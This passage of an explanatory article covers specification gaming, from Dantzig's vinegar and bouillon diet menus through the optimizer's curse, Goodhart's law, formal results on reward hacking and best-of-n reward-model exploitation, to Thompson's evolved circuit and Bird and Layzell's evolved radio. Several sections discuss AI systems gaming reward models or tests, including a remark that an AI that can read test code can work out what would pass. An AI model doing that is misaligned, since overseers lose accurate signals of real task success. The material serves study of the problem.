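# Optimized solutions that reveal flaws in their own problem specification

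## What a problem specification contains and what it leaves out

Optimization is the search for the best answer to a written problem. The problem usually gives a score to raise or lower and conditions that every answer must meet, and a computer then compares far more candidates than a person could. Factories, hospitals and freight companies plan this way. Sometimes the answer meets every written condition but is useless to the people who asked for it. A circuit evolved to oscillate was instead picking up a nearby computer's radio signal, and proof-checking software has accepted valid proofs of statements that nobody meant to make. AI researchers often call this specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

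The phenomenon is much older than its name. In an early case, George Dantzig, the mathematician who devised the standard method for a large class of optimization problems, used it to plan his own diet.

### Dantzig's diet

In 1947 Dantzig needed a problem to test the simplex method on. The method was his procedure for solving linear programs, problems in which the score and all the conditions are weighted sums of the quantities to choose. The economist George Stigler had asked two years earlier how cheaply a person could buy an adequate diet. Nine clerks with desk calculators applied the method to Stigler's data, 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements, and after about 120 man-days arrived at $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's own estimate. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) reprints passages in which Stigler wrote that "no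 one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." He knew he had left out palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods, and noted that dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much as his because dieticians allow for them.

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, describes what he did next. He widened the list to more than 500 foods, capped the diet at 1,500 calories a day and dropped cost as the objective. The trouble with diets, he reasoned, is hunger, so he would maximize the feeling of being full. In symbols, the problem was roughly this:

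maximize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

where xⱼ is the daily amount of food j, never negative, and cⱼ is the fullness that one unit of it provides. For cⱼ he used the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. Each nutritional requirement is another weighted sum that must reach some minimum, and the calorie limit is one that must stay under 1,500. He fed the data into RAND's IBM 701 on punched cards and told his wife Anne to cook whatever came out.

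When Dantzig read the first evening's menu to his wife, she found it odd but conceivable until the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. He traced the error to his food data, which listed vinegar as a weak acid with zero water content, so every pound of it counted as a full pound toward fullness. The calorie figure must have been wrong too, though Dantzig does not mention this, since 500 gallons can fit under 1,500 calories only if a gallon has three calories or fewer. He decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it.

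The next day's menu looked plausible apart from 200 bouillon cubes. At breakfast Dantzig tested how many he could tolerate by stirring four into a cup of hot water, and he spat out the brine. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements didn't limit salt. The doctor replied that no limit was necessary because most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day.

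With that limit missing, the second diet would very likely have killed him. Bouillon cubes today weigh 4 grams or more and are generally 40 to 60 percent salt, according to *Sodium Reduction in Bouillon*. If those of the 1950s were similar, 200 cubes contained at least 320 grams of salt, or about 126 grams of sodium. *A Systematic Review of Fatalities Related to Acute Ingestion of Salt* (Campbell and Train, 2017) covers 35 deaths, including those of four adults whose estimated dose was under 25 grams of sodium.

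On the third day the menu called for two pounds of bran. Anne doubted he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls, finely milled. With bran capped in the model, the fourth menu was almost the same as the third, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran. Anne then put him on a diet she devised using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

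Dantzig wrote this down nearly forty years later and clearly enjoyed telling it, so the quantities may not be exact, but the mechanism does not depend on them. In a linear program, the five-hundredth gallon adds as much to the score as the first, so the score never reflects that a person has had enough. Whenever a linear program has a best answer, it also has one with no more non-zero quantities than there are conditions, so a short list of requirements tends to produce a few foods in large amounts. The repairs were also narrow. A cap on bouillon does not limit any other salty food, and the cap on bran did not limit molasses.

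Dantzig says that upper bounds on variables in linear programming began with the bouillon cap. Dantzig and Johnson (1957), in *Upper Bounded Variables in Linear Programming*, observed that such bounds become more common as models become more realistic, because they stop the favoured activities from carrying "the whole load". Diet modellers still use them. Baungaard, Aceves-Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Application of acceptability in dietary optimisation models*, reviewed 49 studies that set out to produce acceptable diets. They found that 32 used upper and lower bounds, the most common method, and that 13 never defined "acceptable".

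### The terms

The story supplies an example of nearly every term that the later cases need.

The *specification* is the problem as written down for the search. It includes the objective, the constraints, and the model or test code that scores the candidates. Dantzig's consisted of his food table, his fullness formula, the nutritional minimums and the calorie cap. The *intended problem* is what the people who posed it wanted solved, including conditions they never wrote down. Dantzig wanted to lose weight without going hungry. He also wanted to survive the diet, but he hadn't included that condition in the specification.

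An *optimizer* is any process that searches many candidates and keeps the ones that score best. Here it was a linear-programming routine, but it can also be an evolutionary algorithm, a gradient method or an AI system. A *checker* is the procedure that decides whether a candidate meets the specification. For a diet, it only has to add up the nutrients and calories and confirm that no other combination of foods scores higher. In other fields, it may be a measurement, a simulation, a test suite or a program that verifies proofs.

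An *exploit* is a solution that meets the specification but does not solve the intended problem. A problem is *misposed* if it has an exploit. The vinegar diet was an exploit, and all four versions of Dantzig's diet problem were misposed.

*Understanding a solution* means being able to say which features make it work and under what conditions it would stop working. Dantzig was able to reject the vinegar diet before he understood it. He understood it once he found the zero in the water column, because he could then say that correcting the entry would remove the vinegar from the diet.

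### From the wish to the solution

Several translations separated what Dantzig wanted from what the 701 printed, and each can go wrong in its own way. The wish had to be turned into written conditions, the conditions into a mathematical model, the model into a check, and the checked answer into something a person would eat.

People who write down what they want leave out what seems too obvious to state, as with the doctor and the salt. They also replace what they want with something they can measure, as when Dantzig used dry weight in place of fullness. The same difficulty arises in professional practice. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned paid consulting projects into 31 tasks for AI agents. The agents received the client's original materials and could question a simulated client, who would disclose facts about the business but give no technical advice. Hidden checks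 then tested each delivery against the client's real requirements. Among deliveries that met every requirement, the eleven models' average objective values were 97 to 101 percent as good as the human experts'. Depending on the model, 45 to 88 percent of deliveries met every requirement. The quality figures cover only the tasks each model passed, and some failures were coding errors, so the gap does not measure misunderstood requirements alone. Still, most of the marks the agents lost were for breaking a requirement rather than for optimizing badly.

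The next translation turns sentences into variables, coefficients and inequalities. The false zero for vinegar entered at this step. A solver works on the model without access to the sentences behind it, so its report of success applies only to the model. The status *optimal* means that no feasible answer to the model scores better. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) tested five language models fine-tuned to write optimization programs. Of the 458 programs that finished with this status, 166 (36.2 percent) gave a wrong answer to the task. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports a wider gap on problems that combine several parts. The solver found a feasible answer for 91.1 percent of the programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2, by now an older model, but only 0.5 percent of its formulations were correct. Such errors produce no error message, though their rates vary a great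 deal with the language model and the test set.

A check can also cover less than the model contains. Tests of AI-written optimization models commonly compare only the optimal value with a reference answer. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, point out that a model with the wrong conditions can return the right value by accident. For example, if Dantzig had left out the three-cube cap on bouillon when the best menu contained none, the total would have been the same, and the omission would have mattered only after some other food came off the list. *OptArgus* (2026) reports that, for some of the systems tested, up to 31.1 percent of the AI-written models whose optimal value matched the reference still misstated the problem.

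An answer that passes the check can still fail when somebody uses it. The check may have relied on a *simulator*, a computer model that predicts how a candidate would behave in the world, and the prediction may be wrong. Dantzig's fullness formula, for example, was a very crude simulator of a stomach.

Some flaws are hard to sort by the translation that produced them. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Specification gaming* separates failures to capture the concept of the task, which lie in the design of the specification, from mistaken assumptions about the environment, which lie in its implementation. Using dry weight as a stand-in for fullness is a design flaw, and the wrong figure for vinegar is an implementation flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of more recent cases, makes a similar division between flawed scoring and insufficiently constrained environments, but acknowledges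 that the boundary is fuzzy because the two together specify the task. The 200 bouillon cubes are harder to place because Dantzig could have removed them either by subtracting points for salt or by capping it.

### Two sets

Let S be the set of everything that meets the specification, and I the set of everything that solves the intended problem. If the task is to find the best score, S contains only the top-scoring candidates among those that satisfy the constraints. If the task sets a threshold, S contains everything that reaches it. An exploit is a member of S that is not in I, and a problem is misposed if S contains any exploits.

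A solution can also lie in I but outside S. For example, when Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food, he also excluded salad dressing. Such errors do harm but rarely cause alarm, because the search returns a worse answer than necessary or none at all. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) makes almost the same comparison for AI-written models, between the set of answers a model allows and the set a reference checker allows. It calls a model over-constrained if it allows only part of the reference set, and under-constrained if it allows answers outside that set. The comparison is exact because both sets have written definitions, but the reference is itself a specification, so a condition missing from both would go unnoticed.

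Even a perfect checker, one that never passes a candidate outside S or fails one inside it, tests only membership of S. Making a checker faster or more rigorous gives more certainty about S but no information about I, unless there are separate grounds for thinking that S lies within I. Engineers have long treated checking against S (verification) and checking against I (validation) as separate jobs. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its purpose in the intended environment and meets the expectations of customers and other stakeholders. Validation also relies on a document, a description of how the product will operate, but it adds realistic conditions and typical users, who bring some of what nobody wrote down.

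The word "exploit" here describes where a solution lies and implies nothing about motives or how the solution was found. In the simplex method, as Dantzig and Johnson set it out for minimizing cost, each variable outside the current solution has a number attached to it. If the number is negative, raising that variable lowers the cost, so the method raises it until some quantity reaches a limit, and then repeats. Vinegar entered Dantzig's diet because its number had the right sign. A modern AI system may or may not represent the difference between what people wrote and what they wanted. Its answer alone cannot show whether it does, because a process with no such representation could have returned the same answer.

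All four of Dantzig's menus were in S, so a flawless checker would have passed every one. Dantzig caught the vinegar by reading the menu, but he didn't catch the bouillon until he tasted it. Anne, who knew something about digestion, caught the bran. The specification contained none of the knowledge they used, so the diet might have gone unchallenged if nobody had read it.

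## Why a stronger search is more likely to find the gaps

The computer's first menu exposed a false zero in Dantzig's food table by including 500 gallons of vinegar. Nobody planning meals by hand would have considered that much vinegar, so the error might otherwise have stayed there for years without harming anyone. A stronger search is more likely to expose such errors partly because picking the highest score favours candidates whose scores are too high, even when the scoring errors are small and unbiased. It also tries more candidates, so it has more chances to hit one whose score is wildly wrong.

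### The optimizer's curse

Suppose each candidate has a true value V and the checker reports a score V + E, where the error E averages zero. The score is right on average for a candidate chosen in advance, but too high on average for the candidate with the highest score, because a positive error makes a candidate more likely to score highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's simplest example, three alternatives are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated.

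The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best alternative then tends to be chosen for its true value, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first reported.

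A search usually compares far more than three candidates. Suppose it compares 1,000, and that V and E are independent and each follow the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the score has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.414.
2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. The best score therefore averages 1.414 × 3.24, or about 4.6.
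3. V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. If all we know is their total, we have no reason to expect either to be larger, so each averages half of it.

The winner therefore has a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. Selecting directly on true value would have given 3.24.

For other normal distributions, the error's expected share of a high score, measured from the average, is

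variance of E ÷ (variance of V + variance of E).

Error makes up a fifth of the winning score's distance above the average if the errors are half as spread out as the true values, and four fifths if they are twice as spread out. Anyone who knows the two variances can subtract the error's share to get a fair estimate of the winner's true value. But if the variances are the same for every candidate, the correction shrinks all the scores toward the average in the same proportion, so the same candidate still wins.

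Whether the winner is an exploit depends on what the job requires. Suppose the job requires a true value V of at least 4, and the specification requires a score of at least 4. The winner's score of 4.6 meets the specification. But given that score, V has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the chance that it reaches 4 is under 1 percent.

More search increases the error but also improves the chosen design. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4. The error also grows slowly, because the largest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this classical bound to selection among AI answers. The optimizer's curse by itself therefore explains why designs disappoint, but not why some are absurd.

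### One design in a million

Absurd designs need a different model. Suppose that one design in a million is an exploit that outscores every honest design. If the search draws N designs at random, the chance of at least one exploit among them is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ.

The chance of finding the exploit is 0.1 percent for a search of 1,000 designs, one half for about 693,000, and 99.995 percent for ten million. Since the exploit outscores every other design, a search that finds it returns it. An engineer who tries 50 designs in a career has one chance in 20,000 of meeting the flaw, and could reasonably believe the specification is sound. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where an error that is rare in the original model can become common in one selected for its score.

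Most optimizers use the scores of earlier candidates to choose later ones instead of drawing at random, which can greatly shorten the path to an exploit. Suppose that a design consists of 20 yes-or-no features and that only one of the 1,048,576 combinations is the exploit. Random search needs about a million tries. If each correct feature raises the score whatever the others are, a search that flips one feature at a time and keeps the improvements finds the exploit within 21 evaluations. If a partial exploit earns nothing, the scores don't indicate where the exploit is, and the search may settle on a legitimate design that no single change improves. Using earlier scores therefore helps most with exploits that a search can approach gradually. An AI system that can read the test code may not need to approach an exploit gradually, because it can work out from the code what would pass.

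A guided search can reach text that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reward models, which are neural networks trained to score text roughly as human raters would. They sampled 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and separately ran a guided search of 1,000 iterations for sequences that one reward model scored highly. By their figures, Llama would write the best sequence from the search about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. That sequence scored only 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, so the search had gone far outside ordinary text without finding an enormous error.

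### Four ways for a score and a goal to separate

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. The basketball example below comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

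| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects favourable errors | A team drafts basketball players on height alone |
| Extremal | Selection leaves the range where the score tracked the goal | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Acting on the score breaks its link to the goal | A teacher alters grades, and nobody learns more |
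| Adversarial | Someone with other aims responds to the score | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The optimizer's curse is the regressional case, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* calls this case the easiest to beat because the statistical correction is known, but considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as the search gets stronger. This can happen when a simplified model fits well only because the terms it omits are small in the range people have observed, which is roughly what went wrong when Dantzig counted the five-hundredth gallon like the first. It can also happen when the world works differently beyond some boundary, as when the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

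A one-in-a-million exploit is typically extremal. The specification was adequate for the designs that people had in mind, and the search left them behind.

### Objectives that cannot be exploited

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when a simplified objective can leave things out without ever favoring worse behavior. They studied reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards how to act. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and its value is the total reward it earns on average. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy value while lowering the true value.

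Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no switch from one set of rooms to another can raise the proxy and lower the true value. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

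Even the safer proxy fails if the robot is allowed to act at random. Cleaning the attic one day in ten scores 0.1 on the proxy and is worth 0.1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day is worth 1 to the owner but scores 0 on the proxy, so the nearly idle robot gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. If a set of policies allows small adjustments in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks them all equal. A policy can be described by how often it leads to each situation and action, with later occurrences counting for less. Its value is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has a single direction in which value rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small adjustment raises the value under one and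 lowers it under the other. Discarding policies with low proxy values does not prevent this, because the remaining policies still allow small adjustments in every direction.

The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, and the freedom to make small adjustments. Skalse and colleagues proved the opposite for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, including the set of all policies that never act at random. They showed that for such a set, some informative proxy is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. A fixed catalogue of designs resembles this finite case, but the proof guarantees only that such a proxy exists. It constructs the proxy by starting from the true reward and shifting it until two policies tie, and a designer who could write down the true reward would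 have little need for a proxy. A proxy that somebody simply picks can be hackable on a finite set too, as the attic-only reward shows.

A hackable proxy also need not cause harm. The definition counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, including pairs that no search would visit. A robot that fully maximizes the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans at least those two rooms, whether or not some of its actions are random, so an owner who wanted two clean rooms would see no exploit even though the proxy is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise observes that hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy does well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to actual harm, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy has a lower true reward than a baseline policy. The best of 1,000 candidates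 in the normal model does not count as reward hacking under that definition, since its true value is 2.3 and the average candidate's is 0. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote flawed proxies by hand and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### When more search does no harm

If the score ranks candidates exactly as the intended problem does, a stronger search only finds better solutions, because the specification has no gaps to exploit.

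If no score is off by more than ε, the damage is limited. Let w be the winner and b the candidate with the highest true value. The true value of w is at least its score minus ε. The score of w is at least that of b, which is at least the true value of b minus ε. So the true value of w is at most 2ε below that of b, however many candidates the search tried. The bound of ε has to hold for every candidate within reach. A small average error does not guarantee this, because one entry like Dantzig's vinegar is enough to break the bound.

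Without a bound, the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If true value and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 is about 72 billion times as likely to come from an even split of 5 and 5 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. Much of a high score then comes from true value. If the likelihood of an error of size x instead falls as 1/x⁴, a heavy-tailed distribution, an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5. A true value of 5 is still some 270,000 times rarer than one near 0, so the high scorers are ordinary candidates with huge errors.

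Kwa and colleagues proved what happens as the required score rises without limit, assuming that error is independent of true value. If the error's tail falls off faster than exponentially and true values have no upper bound, the expected true value also rises without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value returns to that of an unselected candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found an intermediate case. When true values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and errors are exponentially distributed, further selection eventually stops helping but does no harm.

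Light-tailed errors give no protection if their size depends on the candidate. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values are standard normal, candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest are scored exactly. The errors average zero at every true value, yet almost every very high score belongs to a noisy mediocre candidate, and the expected true value approaches 1 as the score rises. (They give the limit as 0, which is also finite, but the noisy candidates with true values nearest 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.) They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why optimizing against reward models does harm in practice, even though the ones they tested looked light-tailed.

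A single wrong number in a model can have the same effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm with one adjustable setting, and calculated each setting's score as if past recommendations swayed the user's tastes less than they did. Over 100,000 random settings, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value. But the setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

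### How much search is too much

Many checkers only pass or fail a candidate. Let p be the fraction of candidates that are right, T the chance that a right one passes and F the chance that a wrong one does. If the search draws candidates independently until one passes, the chance that the accepted candidate is right is

pT ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F).

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) stress in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more attempts cannot raise the share of accepted answers that are right. That share does depend on the difficulty of the problem, through p. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. When half the candidates are right, 99 percent of accepted answers are right, but when one candidate in 1,000 is right, only 9 percent are. People tend to search longest on hard problems, where the same checker is least reliable. Stroebl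 and colleagues found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

Running the same checker many times and taking the majority verdict may not help. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), doing this instead of relying on one verdict lowers the share of right answers from 56 to 50 percent. Most of the wrong answers pass a single check three times in four, so they pass a majority vote nearly every time.

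Where the checker gives a score, more search can help at first and hurt later. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analysed best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. Under their assumptions, expected true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call reward hacking inevitable, although quality rises throughout in one of these four cases.

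Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the turn comes. Suppose that right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, and that both sets of scores are normal. With few samples the averages decide the winner, and with many samples the spreads do. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

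n* = exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1, n* is about 270,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.2, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and about 7 when they differ by 0.5. A modest misjudgement of how much wrong answers vary is therefore enough to confuse a search that is safe at any practical size with one that goes wrong almost at once. Yano and colleagues propose estimating n* from the scores and stopping the search there.

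Training in small steps can also fail without any exploit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a middling reward for a bad answer can stall a model near that answer, even though the best answer has a higher reward. Some other errors in the reward speed up learning.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most pessimistic recent result, which concerns very capable optimizers pursuing a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They assume that perfectly optimizing an arbitrary objective would usually end far worse than acting at random. For example, an untrained robot just falls over, while a highly capable one with a random goal might rearrange the world. Under their conditions, fully optimizing the fixed objective is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want.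 Limiting the optimizer's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives better results than no optimization. The theorem does not cover designers who inspect each result and revise the objective before searching again.

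## Evolved circuits that used physics their designers had not considered

Dantzig's program scored diets from a table of foods, so one wrong entry was enough to make it recommend large amounts of vinegar. Engineers who evolve electronic circuits can avoid this kind of error by building every candidate and measuring it. The score then depends on what the circuit does, but also on anything else in the laboratory that affects the measurement. A search can therefore settle on a circuit that works only on one particular chip, or only with a computer running nearby, and researchers at the University of Sussex evolved examples of both.

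### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes evolving a circuit to distinguish two tones. The tones were square waves, voltages that jump between two levels, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

The circuit ran on a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip with a grid of small logic cells that a user configures by loading a string of bits. The chip has 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, apply a logic function to them and pass on either the result or a neighbour's signal. Configuring each cell took 18 bits, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

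The task would have been trivial with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input against, but Thompson provided neither. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 0.1 or 1 millisecond, roughly five orders of magnitude longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

He used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the better ones of the previous generation. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation, it kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. It spliced two parents together with probability 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

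To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator, a circuit that accumulates voltage over time, took one reading per burst. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. It rises as the average output voltages for the two tones move apart, and the absolute value lets either tone be the high one.

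The constants corrected a flaw in an earlier version of the score. A circuit that copies its input to its output is high half the time for either tone, so it should score zero. But the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two square waves. With both constants set to 1, this difference gave the copying circuits a positive score, and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson measured the effect and chose constants, less than 1 percent apart, that cancelled it.

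He also needed a score that rewarded slight improvements. Earlier attempts had failed because they recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. With the new score, the best circuit in the population developed as follows.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
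| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

Rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, at five seconds per circuit. It made about 250,000 evaluations in a space of about 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

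The waveforms along the way would have looked absurd to a digital designer. A logic cell is a group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally settles fully high or fully low. Digital designers follow rules that give every cell time to settle, so they can ignore the voltages in between. Thompson deliberately left those rules out, so the search could use the in-between voltages and the exact timing of each cell.

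### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which parts of the final circuit mattered, Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output. About half the cells and wires were not on any such path. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and measured the fitness again. If the fitness fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell fixed and tried another.

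The measurements were noisy enough to hide small effects. Fixing any one of several cells in the top left corner made no detectable difference, but fixing all of them clearly did. Thompson tested these cells by watching the output on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, for several minutes after each change.

Thirty-two cells remained that Thompson could not hold constant without harming the circuit. Some had no path to the output. Most of these had only a slight influence, such as an occasional unwanted pulse or a short delay when the tone changed, but one in the bottom right was critical. Two working connections passed through it. No other cell used the result of its own logic function, yet holding that result constant still badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that the isolated cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

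Thompson also tested how much the circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. During evolution the chip had stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. It also handled tones it had never received, giving a steady 5 volts for anything above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for anything below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Heat occasionally made the output for the 10 kHz tone drop briefly to 0 volts, and cold made the output for the 1 kHz tone jump briefly to 5 volts. The circuit could measure time only against the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature.

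Next he loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's fitness fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

Retellings tend to make the circuit sound more fragile or mysterious than it was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, says it worked only at the laboratory's exact temperature, but it worked across a range of 10°C. Layzell, who later studied the circuit with Thompson, pointed out that this range is still narrow. *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, from Christ's College, Cambridge, counts 37 working components, five of them unconnected, while Thompson's paper has 32 cells in all.

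### The evolved radio

Test instruments cannot reach the individual cells inside an FPGA. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) presented a board that made evolved circuits easier to examine. Plug-in parts such as transistors sit on a triangular grid of electronic switches, which can connect them in any combination. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues) describes the grid as 48 × 48 with about 1,500 switches, and says a computer can set them all in under a millisecond.

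Layzell used the board to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate their own regularly repeating signal. Engineers normally set the frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz signal from ten transistors and no capacitors. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes both the oscillators and some circuits that were not oscillators.

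After giving each circuit 5 milliseconds to settle, the equipment took 20 samples of its output over 2 milliseconds. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

fitness = a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average amplitude (the size of the signal), f the average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies sampled, and k a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. At 60 Hz or below, only the amplitude counted.

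Layzell rewarded amplitude, even when the signal was only noise, because a random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates. In preliminary runs he had rewarded only oscillation, and evolution had no partial success to build on. He set the 60 Hz limit to exclude hum from the British mains supply, which runs at 50 Hz, so he had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from its surroundings and had blocked the most obvious one.

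Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1 percent of the target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their signals measured only 10 to 50 millivolts and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell investigated this discrepancy and concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, which were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

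A radio needs an antenna and an input that draws almost no current. The circuit board's copper tracks served as the antenna and led to an open switch, which has a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In a simple test that supported this account, the output voltage of one of these circuits rose and stayed up when someone brought a hand close to it, and fell again if the person was connected to earth. The test showed how sensitive the input was, but not where the signal came from. Bird and Layzell do not report switching off the PCs to see whether the signal disappeared, and their conclusion is cautious.

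The score allowed the radio to evolve gradually. Any circuit that amplified stray signals gained a little from the amplitude term, and one that favoured signals nearer 25 kHz gained more from the frequency term. Layzell had added the amplitude term to help evolution reach real oscillators, but it also rewarded the early stages of a receiver.

Layzell described his reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor" in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004). In their paper, he and Bird treat the radio as a discovery, because they wanted to know how organisms evolve new senses and the board had acquired a sensor that nobody designed. The only earlier example they knew of was a device that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which metal threads grew through a chemical solution. Pask trained it in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone by supplying more current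 when it did well. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly produce such a sensor, because its programmer decides in advance which outside influences exist.

### Two different omissions

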